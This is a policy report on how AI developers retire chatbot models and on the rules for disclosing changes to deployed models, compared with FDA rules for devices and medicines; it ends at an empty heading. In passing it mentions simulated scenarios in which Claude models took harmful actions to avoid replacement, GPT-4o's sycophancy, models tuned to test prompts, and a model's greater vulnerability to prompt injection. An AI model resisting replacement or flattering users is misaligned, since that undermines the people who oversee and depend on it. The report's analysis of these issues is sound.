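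ChatGPT automatically moves conversations from a retired model to a newer one. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, chats with GPT-5.1 Instant continued in GPT-5.3 Instant, and chats with the Thinking and Pro versions continued in their GPT-5.4 equivalents. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* applies the same rule to projects and to custom GPTs, the assistants that users set up with their own instructions. Instructions adjusted to suit the old model may not work as well with the new one.

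A conversation can be moved to a new model more than once. The help article lists GPT-5.3 Instant as a destination for GPT-4o chats, but that model came out on March 3, more than two weeks after GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT. Anyone who continued a GPT-4o chat in between must have used a third model.

Some users object to a model's retirement even when they lose no text. In the forum post *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, one user asked OpenAI to keep GPT-5.1's behaviour, build new abilities on top of it, and stop "turning 'upgrade' into 'replacement'".

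### How much notice developers give

OpenAI has given ChatGPT users anything from two weeks to three months:

| Model | Announced | Retired from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | May 28, 2026 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | May 28, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |

OpenAI announced the last two in the same release note and did not explain why o3 got three times as long.

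API customers can rely on written retirement policies. The next table also includes Google Cloud, which sells access to Gemini, and DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company that hosts models from several developers.

| Company | Policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months' notice for generally available models and 3 months for specialised variants and image models; possibly only 2 weeks for previews |
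| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice for publicly released models |
| Google Cloud | Sets a retirement date once the next stable version is out; blocks new access one month before retirement |
| Microsoft Azure | Keeps generally available models for at least 12 months, then 6 more for existing customers |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days' notice, which it may adjust to match the developer's own schedule |

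These policies aren't strictly comparable, because Microsoft's figures are for how long a model stays available, not how much notice customers get before it is retired. Microsoft also warned in a 2025 version of its page that some models have no deprecation period, only a retirement date.

OpenAI has already fallen short of its own minimum notice period. On October 14, 2026, it announced that the remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their mini versions, would shut down on January 14, 2027. That is 92 days' notice, about half of the six-month minimum OpenAI had published by August. The policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI cited neither in its entry. On October 30, a developer started a thread on OpenAI's community forum about the shutdown "without required notice".

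Fine-tuned versions of these models shut down on the same day as the originals. OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning platform on January 6, so a customer who wants to train a substitute there has to start within 12 weeks of the notice.

Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period for retiring models, but it has also shortened that minimum. In the autumn of 2024, it promised at least six months' notice for every publicly released model except the little-used Claude 1 family, which got 60 days. Claude Opus 3 received 189 days' notice in 2025, but Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose notice came six weeks later, received only 76. Every model that Anthropic has deprecated since December 2025 and given a retirement date has had between 60 and 62 days. Anthropic partly makes up for this by publishing the earliest date on which each active model could be retired from the API,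 generally a year after launch. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is November 9, 2027.

### Why API customers get longer

A company that builds software on a model has to choose a replacement, test it and change its code before the old model starts returning errors. OpenAI gives this reason for its API notice periods. ChatGPT users don't have to change any code, so OpenAI can move them to another model overnight without causing technical failures. Large organisations can turn on selected older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

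A notice period also costs money, since the developer has to keep running a model that few people use. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones.

The difference in notice between developers and ChatGPT users is clearest for GPT-4o. On November 18, 2025, OpenAI gave developers 91 days' notice that it would remove `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the API alias for the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, on February 17, 2026. ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o in the same week, with 15 days' notice. VentureBeat pointed out in November that the API notice left it unclear how long GPT-4o would stay in consumer products, but OpenAI did not say until the end of January.

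Longer notice doesn't help much if the replacement is soon retired too. OpenAI recommended that users of `chatgpt-4o-latest` move to `gpt-5.1-chat-latest`. Nine weeks after the old alias shut down, OpenAI announced that it would retire the new one, which stopped working on July 23. A developer who followed the recommendation had to migrate twice within about five months. In an April 2025 comment reproduced in Willison (2025), Ted Sanders of OpenAI said the company generally did not want to make developers "swap models every few months".

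### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT

OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, quickly restored it, and promised "plenty of notice" before removing it again. In the January announcement, OpenAI (2026) gave two main reasons for the retirement. The first was that it had used feedback from GPT-4o's users to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and add controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The second was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI acknowledged that some people would find the loss frustrating.

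Fortune (2026) estimated that the 0.1% figure could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The figure probably understates demand, because only paying users could pick GPT-4o from the menu. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could pick it. OpenAI didn't publish the share among paying users, which would have been a fairer measure.

OpenAI also wrote that there were "no changes at this time" in the API, which was true only in the sense that it had already announced the removal of `chatgpt-4o-latest`. The API kept older snapshots of GPT-4o but not the version that ChatGPT's users knew. In March 2025, OpenAI had said it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated snapshot. Wu (2026) points out in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it never released one, and that the newest fixed version dates from November 2024. A user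 who moved to the API to keep GPT-4o would have found a noticeably older model.

Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until April 3, seven weeks longer than everyone else. This exception appears in OpenAI's help article but not in the announcement.

### What users said they lost

Many of the protests were about users' attachment to the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of #keep4o posts, quotes a user who had named the chatbot Rui and felt that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another user compared being forced to change models to meeting a new person.

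Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 original posts on X from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts by theme, reasons for keeping GPT-4o and requests. Users valued the relationship they had built with the model, but they also argued that the replacements were inadequate and that OpenAI had managed the changes badly. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default, long enough for many people to build habits around it.

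*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, instead interprets the campaign as grief over a lost attachment and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That seems too strong, since OpenAI itself accepted that some users needed time to move practical work, such as generating creative ideas, to another model. But posts can only show what people believed about the replacements, and testing those beliefs requires comparing the models themselves. Wu's sample also consists of people who chose to post under a campaign hashtag, so it explains their reasons but not how common those reasons were among other users.

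OpenAI may have meant to remove some of what users missed. According to Fortune, users complained that GPT-5.2 had more guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. In a November 2025 post that Wu quotes, an OpenAI employee known online as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model". OpenAI doesn't discuss safety as a reason in its retirement announcement.

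The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after OpenAI retired the model. On October 7, 2026, a supporter called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without its training data or methods, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). BlueBeba complained that OpenAI considered the model too outdated to offer but too valuable to release. Publishing the weights would give users access without OpenAI having to pay to run the model. However, OpenAI could not undo the release, and it could no longer add safeguards for users who became dependent on the model.

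The same argument has started over a newer model. In November 2026, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, whose flagship version had reached ChatGPT only in July. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of the model called its successor, GPT-6.2, inferior.

### One model, several retirement dates

A model can retire on one service and carry on for months on another:

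| Model | First service to drop it | Later service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic's API, April 20, 2026 | Amazon Bedrock, September 10, 2026 | 143 days |
| Cohere's Command R (March 2024) | Cohere's API, September 15, 2025 | Amazon Bedrock, August 19, 2026 | 338 days |
| GPT-4.1 | ChatGPT, February 13, 2026 | OpenAI's API, January 14, 2027 | 335 days |

Abraham and Bucknall documented the first two cases and found no public notice explaining the difference in Cohere's dates. GPT-4.1 also has a third date, June 1, when GitHub dropped it from Copilot after giving users 25 days' notice. That was more than seven months before OpenAI's shutdown date for the model in its API.

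Anthropic warns customers that Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud service set their own retirement dates for Claude models, and it tells cloud customers to look up the dates that apply to them. It emails customers about retirements on its own API but advises cloud customers not to rely on getting an email.

A model can remain available on another host after its developer retires it, which can be useful. A researcher who needed to rerun an experiment on Claude 3 Haiku could still have used Bedrock in the summer of 2026. But this also means that people may still be using a "retired" model, so anyone investigating a fault in an old model has to check every host.

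Even a single company's notices can be inconsistent. In one thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that an email about the shutdown of text-to-speech models had no matching entry on the deprecations page. The page now lists those models with a notice date of October 1, 2026, so a later reader can't tell that the entry was ever missing. OpenAI has since made dates easier to monitor by adding an optional shutdown date to the model information available through its API.

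### Anthropic's promises to retired models

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models has downsides. Users have to migrate, researchers lose access to models they are studying, and retirement creates risks to safety and to the models' welfare, if they have any. The safety concern comes partly from simulated scenarios in which Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement.

In November 2025 Anthropic published its Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation. It promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to store the interview with the weights. Anthropic said it would record any preferences the model expressed about future models, but did not promise to act on them.

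Anthropic first tried its retirement interview process on the later version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, often called Sonnet 3.6. The model was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to particular models. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available after its official retirement date of January 5, 2026, both to paying users of the Claude app and, on request, to API customers.

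Anthropic has had to keep up a fast schedule of interviews with models before retiring them. *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* (Hong) counts eight retirements in the year to May 2026. Anthropic's retirement entries give dates and replacements but don't mention interviews, so customers can't tell from them whether Anthropic interviewed each model. The models' answers are also hard to interpret, because how a model talks about its own retirement depends on how Anthropic trained it.

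A developer that preserves an old model's weights can later run new tests on it, as OpenAI did when it measured how the August 2025 version of GPT-5 had handled users in distress. Outsiders can't test weights in private storage or confirm that they still exist. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again but has set no date.

### How the replacement differs

The table compares three notices with the five things that customers need to know.

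| | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-4o in OpenAI's API | Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 13, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | January 22, 2027 |
| Reason | Low use; better personality in newer models | General statement about newer models | General need for capacity |
| Replacement | Newer GPT-5 models | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Known differences | Warmth and style, in words | None | Migration guide |
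| Exceptions | Custom GPTs for business customers | Dedicated capacity, in some cases | Other hosts' schedules |

None of these notices gives a safety or behaviour score for both the old model and its replacement. OpenAI had already published figures in its GPT-5 system card showing that GPT-4o was much more sycophantic than the main GPT-5 model. The GPT-4o notice could have included this comparison, updated for GPT-5.2, to show users that part of the change in manner was deliberate. This might not have persuaded people who loved GPT-4o, but it would have given them a better reason for the retirement than low usage.

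Anthropic is more thorough about differences that break code. Its newer models reject several older settings, including temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are. Its documentation explains what customers should do instead. OpenAI once added a footnote recommending GPT-4.1 over GPT-5 as a replacement for GPT-4 when speed mattered and the task needed no reasoning. Such details help customers keep their software running, but they don't help them predict whether the new model will refuse more requests or flatter more users.

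Both companies tell customers to run their own tests, which is sound advice because no developer can anticipate every use, and Sanders called it impossible to prevent regressions for all of them. The advice works less well when the recommended replacement changes during the notice period. In August 2026, OpenAI's page listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the recommended replacement for GPT-5, and later listed GPT-6.1 Sol for the same December shutdown. Anthropic also updates old entries. Its September 2024 notice originally listed Claude 3 Haiku as the replacement for Claude 1, and now lists a Claude Haiku model from October 2025. Current recommendations are more useful to customers who still have to migrate, but unless the edits are dated, nobody can see what customers were originally told to test.

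Customers can't easily use system cards to compare a retiring model with its replacement, because the replacement is often several generations newer and OpenAI warns that scores from different cards may not be comparable. A customer moving from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Luna therefore needs to test both models side by side, which they can do through OpenAI's standard API only until January 14, 2027.

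## Which changes must be disclosed under company policies and AI laws

Retirement policies specify how many days' notice customers get, but rules about changes to a model that stays in service rarely contain numbers. These rules apply when a change is "material", "substantial" or "significant", and they mostly let the developer decide what those words mean.

The problem of materiality is deciding how large a change must be before it requires new tests or a public notice. If developers had to disclose every edit, they would publish many trivial notices, but a rule limited to new models would miss most of the changes that users have complained about. Abraham and Bucknall point out that current AI rules seldom tie materiality to a measurable change in behaviour.

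A developer also has to choose what to compare the new version with. Suppose it must fully retest a model whenever a safety score falls by at least 3 points, and five updates in a row each lower the score by 2. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, it never has to retest, even though the score has fallen by 10 points in total. If it compares each version with the last one it fully tested, the second update triggers a retest. Either way, the developer has to do some testing on every update to know whether a full retest is required.

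### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a safety framework, a public policy for managing the most severe risks from their models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, requires a Risk Report every three to six months covering all of the company's publicly deployed models. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, dangerous misalignment and automated research.

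For safeguards, Anthropic instead promises to keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. Each report describes Anthropic's models and practices as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic changed a safeguard the day after that date and published its next report six months after the last, it could disclose the change about seven months after making it without breaking the policy.

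An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a more measurable trigger. From October 2024, it required the company to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from further training. Effective compute combines computing power with training efficiency, so using twice the computing power twice as efficiently would count as a fourfold increase. The six-month limit also covered small updates that add up over time. The limit was originally three months, and Anthropic (2026) admits that the company once overran it by three days. Anthropic lengthened the limit because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. The current policy no longer has this trigger, but regular Risk Reports still limit how long changes can accumulate without review.

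A developer that judges its own changes also faces the consequences of its judgment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group that studies AI governance, gives this conflict of interest as one justification for rewriting the policy in February 2026. Under the old rules, Anthropic could have faced expensive new safeguards or even a pause if it declared that a model had crossed a high capability threshold, so it had a reason not to declare it. A weaker incentive remains when the only consequence is another report.

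Another part of Anthropic's policy has a better test. A Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if the public version leaves out information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" in judging the overall risk. A similar test for model changes would make the developer consider what outsiders need to know.

### How Anthropic recorded its judgement on Opus 4.8

The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, describes a typical decision about materiality. Anthropic ran capability tests on several snapshots of the model. Its specialists wrote up their findings, other staff commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, made the final decision. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and that the catastrophic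 risk from releasing it remained low. On tests related to autonomy, Opus 4.8 scored between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

Opus 4.8 was the most capable model Anthropic had made generally available, but the policy compares it with any model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, including one with restricted access. A model can therefore be much more capable than those previously available to the public without requiring a new analysis. Anthropic discussed the additional risks of general access separately in the system card.

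The finding also covers only catastrophic risks. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection in several settings, although its safeguards closed the gap. That change would matter to a company that lets Claude act on web pages or emails, but it doesn't affect whether the model advances the frontier. Customers learned of it because Anthropic publishes a system card with every major release, and a smaller update might not get one.

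### OpenAI's and Google's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not addressed by OpenAI's existing safeguards. Examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, significant changes to how it deploys an existing model (such as releasing the model's weights), and incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". If OpenAI fine-tunes a model that was below the High threshold, it ordinarily adds no safety measures unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

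In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for "major deployments", but the disclosure section doesn't explain what makes a deployment major. The framework tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Sycophancy falls outside all three. OpenAI published this version on April 15, 2025, nine days before it began rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o. In the same revision, it moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to the Model Spec and OpenAI's usage rules.

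OpenAI is rewriting the framework because GPT-6 Astra came close to its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI applied this to retraining deployed models, its staff would have to document the dangers of a new reward signal before training on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

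Google's framework depends on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no precautions. Under version 3, from September 2025, Google assesses a model at its first external release and again after a meaningful jump in capability, according to the third-party summary *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to give early warning. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released on April 17, 2026, adds "tracked" levels in certain domains, according to an updated post by Google DeepMind (2025). An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but criticised Google's continued reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

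In all three frameworks, the main trigger for new tests is a rise in capability. A developer can make a model more flattering, more forgetful or worse at programming without coming close to meeting that condition.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. A provider must keep technical documentation about each model up to date and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, on request. The documentation must describe the training process and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A provider that began rewarding a model for thumbs-up clicks would have changed what the model is optimised for, so it would have good reason to update the documentation. The public has no right to see this documentation. The provider must also give companies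 that build products on the model a separate, shorter set of information about its capabilities and limitations, and keep it current.

The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories to the transparency chapter agree to update a model's documentation for new versions and to keep the old documentation for ten years after the model's release. An investigator could therefore reconstruct a history of changes that users never saw.

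The Act adds duties for the most advanced models, which it classes as having systemic risk. Under the Code, their developers write a Safety and Security Model Report and give it to the AI Office. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on May 28, OpenAI (2026) says it will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for considering the risks acceptable has been "materially undermined". This could happen if further training materially changed the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations materially increased the risk, or a serious incident occurred.

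OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

The exception for a forthcoming model makes sense if OpenAI is about to retire the old model. But OpenAI often keeps old models available for months after releasing a better one, and in the autumn of 2026 it released models so quickly that a stronger one was often only weeks away.

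Under the Code, a developer that deliberately makes a change requiring a new Model Report must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. OpenAI may run lighter tests on an updated model to decide whether the model needs a full assessment. It does not promise to run these tests every time, so it might miss a change that would have justified a full assessment.

Officials see more of these reports than the public does. The Code requires signatories to publish a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets them remove sensitive details. OpenAI says it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports when a model launches, but it doesn't promise to do so for later updates.

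The Commission has published one numerical threshold for modifications, but it mainly concerns companies that fine-tune someone else's model. A company generally takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. As Abraham and Bucknall note, this threshold doesn't cover many changes to a deployed system. Editing a system prompt uses no training compute, so no edit, however harmful, could reach the threshold.

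The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report includes details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and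 the involvement of outside evaluators.

The law does not define "substantially modified" but requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. This suits a fast-moving technology, but it lets a company write a definition too vague for anyone to prove a violation. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

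OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the company's official framework under the California law, but it never uses the phrase "substantially modified". The closest passage, on lighter tests, lists the release of an updated model as a possible reason to check whether a Model Report needs updating. This doesn't make clear whether retraining GPT-5 Instant to handle distress, for example, would count as a substantial modification. Anthropic keeps its California commitments in separate compliance documents because its Responsible Scaling Policy uses its own definition of catastrophic risk.

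New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Legislators then amended it to follow California's law closely, including the duty to report on substantially modified models. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and could be an improvement if auditors see a company's unpublished changes, because someone outside the company could then check whether it applies its own definition consistently.

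### Incident reports are a separate duty

Incident reports cover harm or serious danger, whether or not the developer has changed the model. In California, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. The EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

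These incident reports go to officials, and many harmful updates would not require one. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as injuries caused by loss of control over a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. An update that made a chatbot flatter millions of people would probably not qualify. The EU's definition is broader and includes serious harm to a person's health, but someone would have to connect the harm to the model.

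OpenAI says it detects incidents through automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press. It then investigates the cause and scope, and decides whether the law requires a report. It may also write a retrospective "if needed" to record what it has learned, but it does not commit to publishing one. A developer could meet all its incident duties without telling users which update caused the problem. In the EU, a serious incident can also be a reason to update the Model Report.

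### Three proposed triggers

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace "material change" with three more specific triggers, each with its own consequence:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Fully re-evaluate the model |
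| Drift | A large enough change in answers to a big, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, router, tool, reasoning budget or tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model) | Log the change publicly within a fixed time |

The component trigger is the most useful addition because it doesn't depend on the developer's opinion of how important a change is. A developer knows when it has edited a system prompt, but may not know that the edit has made the model worse at programming. Anthropic didn't know this when it added word limits to Claude Code. Under this rule, it would have logged the edit anyway, and users who noticed a decline that week would have had a possible cause to investigate.

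However, the list of components covers only the software around the model. Retraining with a new reward signal changes the weights, so the developer would have to disclose it only if the capability or drift tests detected it.

A developer could measure drift by sending the same prompts to the old and new versions, converting the answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning), and comparing the embeddings. It could also count how often each version follows a required format. These methods measure how much the answers have changed but not whether the change matters. Suppose 20 of 10,000 test prompts come from people in distress, and an update ruins the answers to all 20. The average change across the whole set would be small, because only 0.2% of the answers changed. A harmless update that made every answer slightly shorter could produce a much larger average change.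 A developer could reduce this problem by setting separate thresholds for sensitive subjects.

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge several limits of their proposal. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and someone would still have to make value judgements about which behaviours matter and how much drift to allow. A developer could also tune its model to the test prompts while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Rotating the tests, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would make this harder but not impossible. The proposal fits models that a developer hosts itself better than open-weight models, which anyone can modify after downloading them. It also doesn't address terms of service that restrict outside testing, so Abraham and Bucknall recommend separate legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

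### Four changes under every rule

The table shows how each rule applies to four kinds of change that developers have made: OpenAI's reward for thumbs-up clicks, Anthropic's word limits in Claude Code, its stricter cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5, and its lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code. The answers are for a hypothetical large developer that is covered by every rule and makes the same kind of change in early 2027. They are interpretations, since no regulator or court has ruled on these cases.

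| Rule | New reward signal | One system prompt line | Stricter classifier | Lower default effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | New analysis only if the model is significantly more capable | No | In the next Risk Report, if noteworthy | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | New tests only after an unexpected, significant gain in capability | No | Only if it makes the existing safeguards report inapplicable | No |
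| Google's framework | New assessment only after a meaningful gain in capability | No | Probably not | No |
| EU technical documentation | Probably, but not public | Probably not | Possibly, but not public | Probably not |
| EU Model Report | Only if it undermines the case that risks are acceptable | Very unlikely | Unlikely, since it should reduce risk | Very unlikely |
| California's SB 53 | Only if "substantial" under the company's own test | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
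| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
| Abraham and Bucknall's proposal | Only if capability or drift tests detect it | Public log | Public log; full re-evaluation if refusals change enough | Public log |

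None of the current rules would clearly require prompt public notice of any of these changes. The developers eventually disclosed all four, but they disclosed the reward signal and the prompt line only after users complained.

California's law and the companies' frameworks are narrow because they are meant to prevent disasters. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, covers harms on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Requiring a full safety assessment for every prompt edit would be expensive and could delay urgent repairs. Weeks of compulsory tests would have held up OpenAI's overnight change to GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025.

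A public log avoids that problem because the developer can make the change first and record it afterwards. The proposed capability trigger is harder to justify for the stricter classifier. If the classifier made the system refuse many more requests on the safety test, the developer would have to re-evaluate the whole model, even though it had made the change to reduce risk. Testing the classifier for false alarms would take fewer resources and be more relevant.

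## Change-disclosure rules for medical devices, medicines, vehicles and aircraft

Like AI developers, companies that change the software in a heart monitor or the dye in a tablet have to work out whether the change is large enough to report. Regulators have spent decades writing rules for that decision. The rules differ in who decides, what evidence the company files and how much of that evidence the public sees.

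### Medical devices: when a software change needs a new submission

Many medical devices reach the US market through a submission called a 510(k), in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker must submit a new 510(k) for any later change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness" of the device, or that is a major change in what the device is for.

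The maker makes this decision first. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives it four main questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity?
2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the existing controls don't cover, or require new controls to prevent such harm?
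4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job?

A yes to either of the first two questions usually means that the maker doesn't need to file a submission, and a yes to either of the last two usually means that it does. A maker that decides against filing must record its decision and show the record to an FDA inspector on request. This applies even if the maker calls the change a patch or a tweak, since the FDA treats both as design changes.

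The rule also covers significant improvements, so a maker that changes a device to give patients much better results probably needs clearance first. By that standard, OpenAI would have had to submit GPT-5 Instant for review before releasing the October 2025 version, which it had retrained to help people in distress.

Small declines also aren't supposed to add up unnoticed. The maker compares each changed device with the last version the FDA cleared and files a new submission once the cumulative effect crosses the threshold. It also has to assess simultaneous changes separately and together. OpenAI suspected that an interaction between changes made GPT-4o sycophantic, and a combined assessment might have caught it.

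### Approving changes in advance

A maker can improve an AI medical device by retraining it on new data, but filing a new submission with the FDA each time would be slow. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans. The maker files the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without a new submission.

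FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists a small number of specific changes and explains whether software will make them automatically and whether every device will get them.
- **Modification protocol.** The maker sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release, and fixes the acceptance limits in advance.
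- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in total.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan allows it to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. If false alarms fall significantly and the share of real emergencies detected stays within a set margin of the original device's, the maker can release the retrained model, update the labelling and tell users. In a second scenario, the retrained model also predicts instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

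The maker also has to follow the test method in its plan. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to judge the results against a different reference standard (the accepted right answers) than the plan specified. The company would probably need to make a new submission even if the software has improved.

If an update does not meet its limits, the maker records the failure and does not release the update. The maker may test again only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

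### Medicines: four speeds of change

A company that sells an approved medicine in the United States must notify the FDA of every change to the conditions in the approval, except for variations the approval already allows. *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sorts changes by their potential to harm the product's quality.

| Potential for harm | When the company can distribute the changed product | Example |
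|---|---|---|
| Substantial | After FDA approval | A new sterilisation method that may affect sterility |
| Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless it objects | A new container seal that doesn't affect the drug's quality |
| Moderate, in categories the FDA has singled out | As soon as the FDA receives the notice | A stronger warning on the label |
| Minimal | Immediately, with details in the next annual report | Less of an ingredient that affects only colour |

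The company first decides which tier a change belongs to. For an ordinary moderate change, the FDA then has 30 days to tell the company that the change needs approval or that required information is missing.

Even for changes in the lowest tier, the annual report must include the date of each change, a full description and data from any studies of its effects. The FDA can therefore learn more about a reduction in a tablet's dye than the public learned about a model update from any of OpenAI's eleven release notes, none of which contained a test score.

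The rule for changing warnings would suit AI well. A company can strengthen a warning immediately but generally needs approval to weaken one. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could have added its instruction against flattery to GPT-4o's system prompt overnight, but would have needed a review before removing it.

Medicine makers can also get advance approval for a test protocol that sets acceptance limits for a particular type of manufacturing change. The FDA may then let them report such changes in a lower tier. This arrangement closely resembles the change plan for devices.

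### Vehicles: audited updates and recalls

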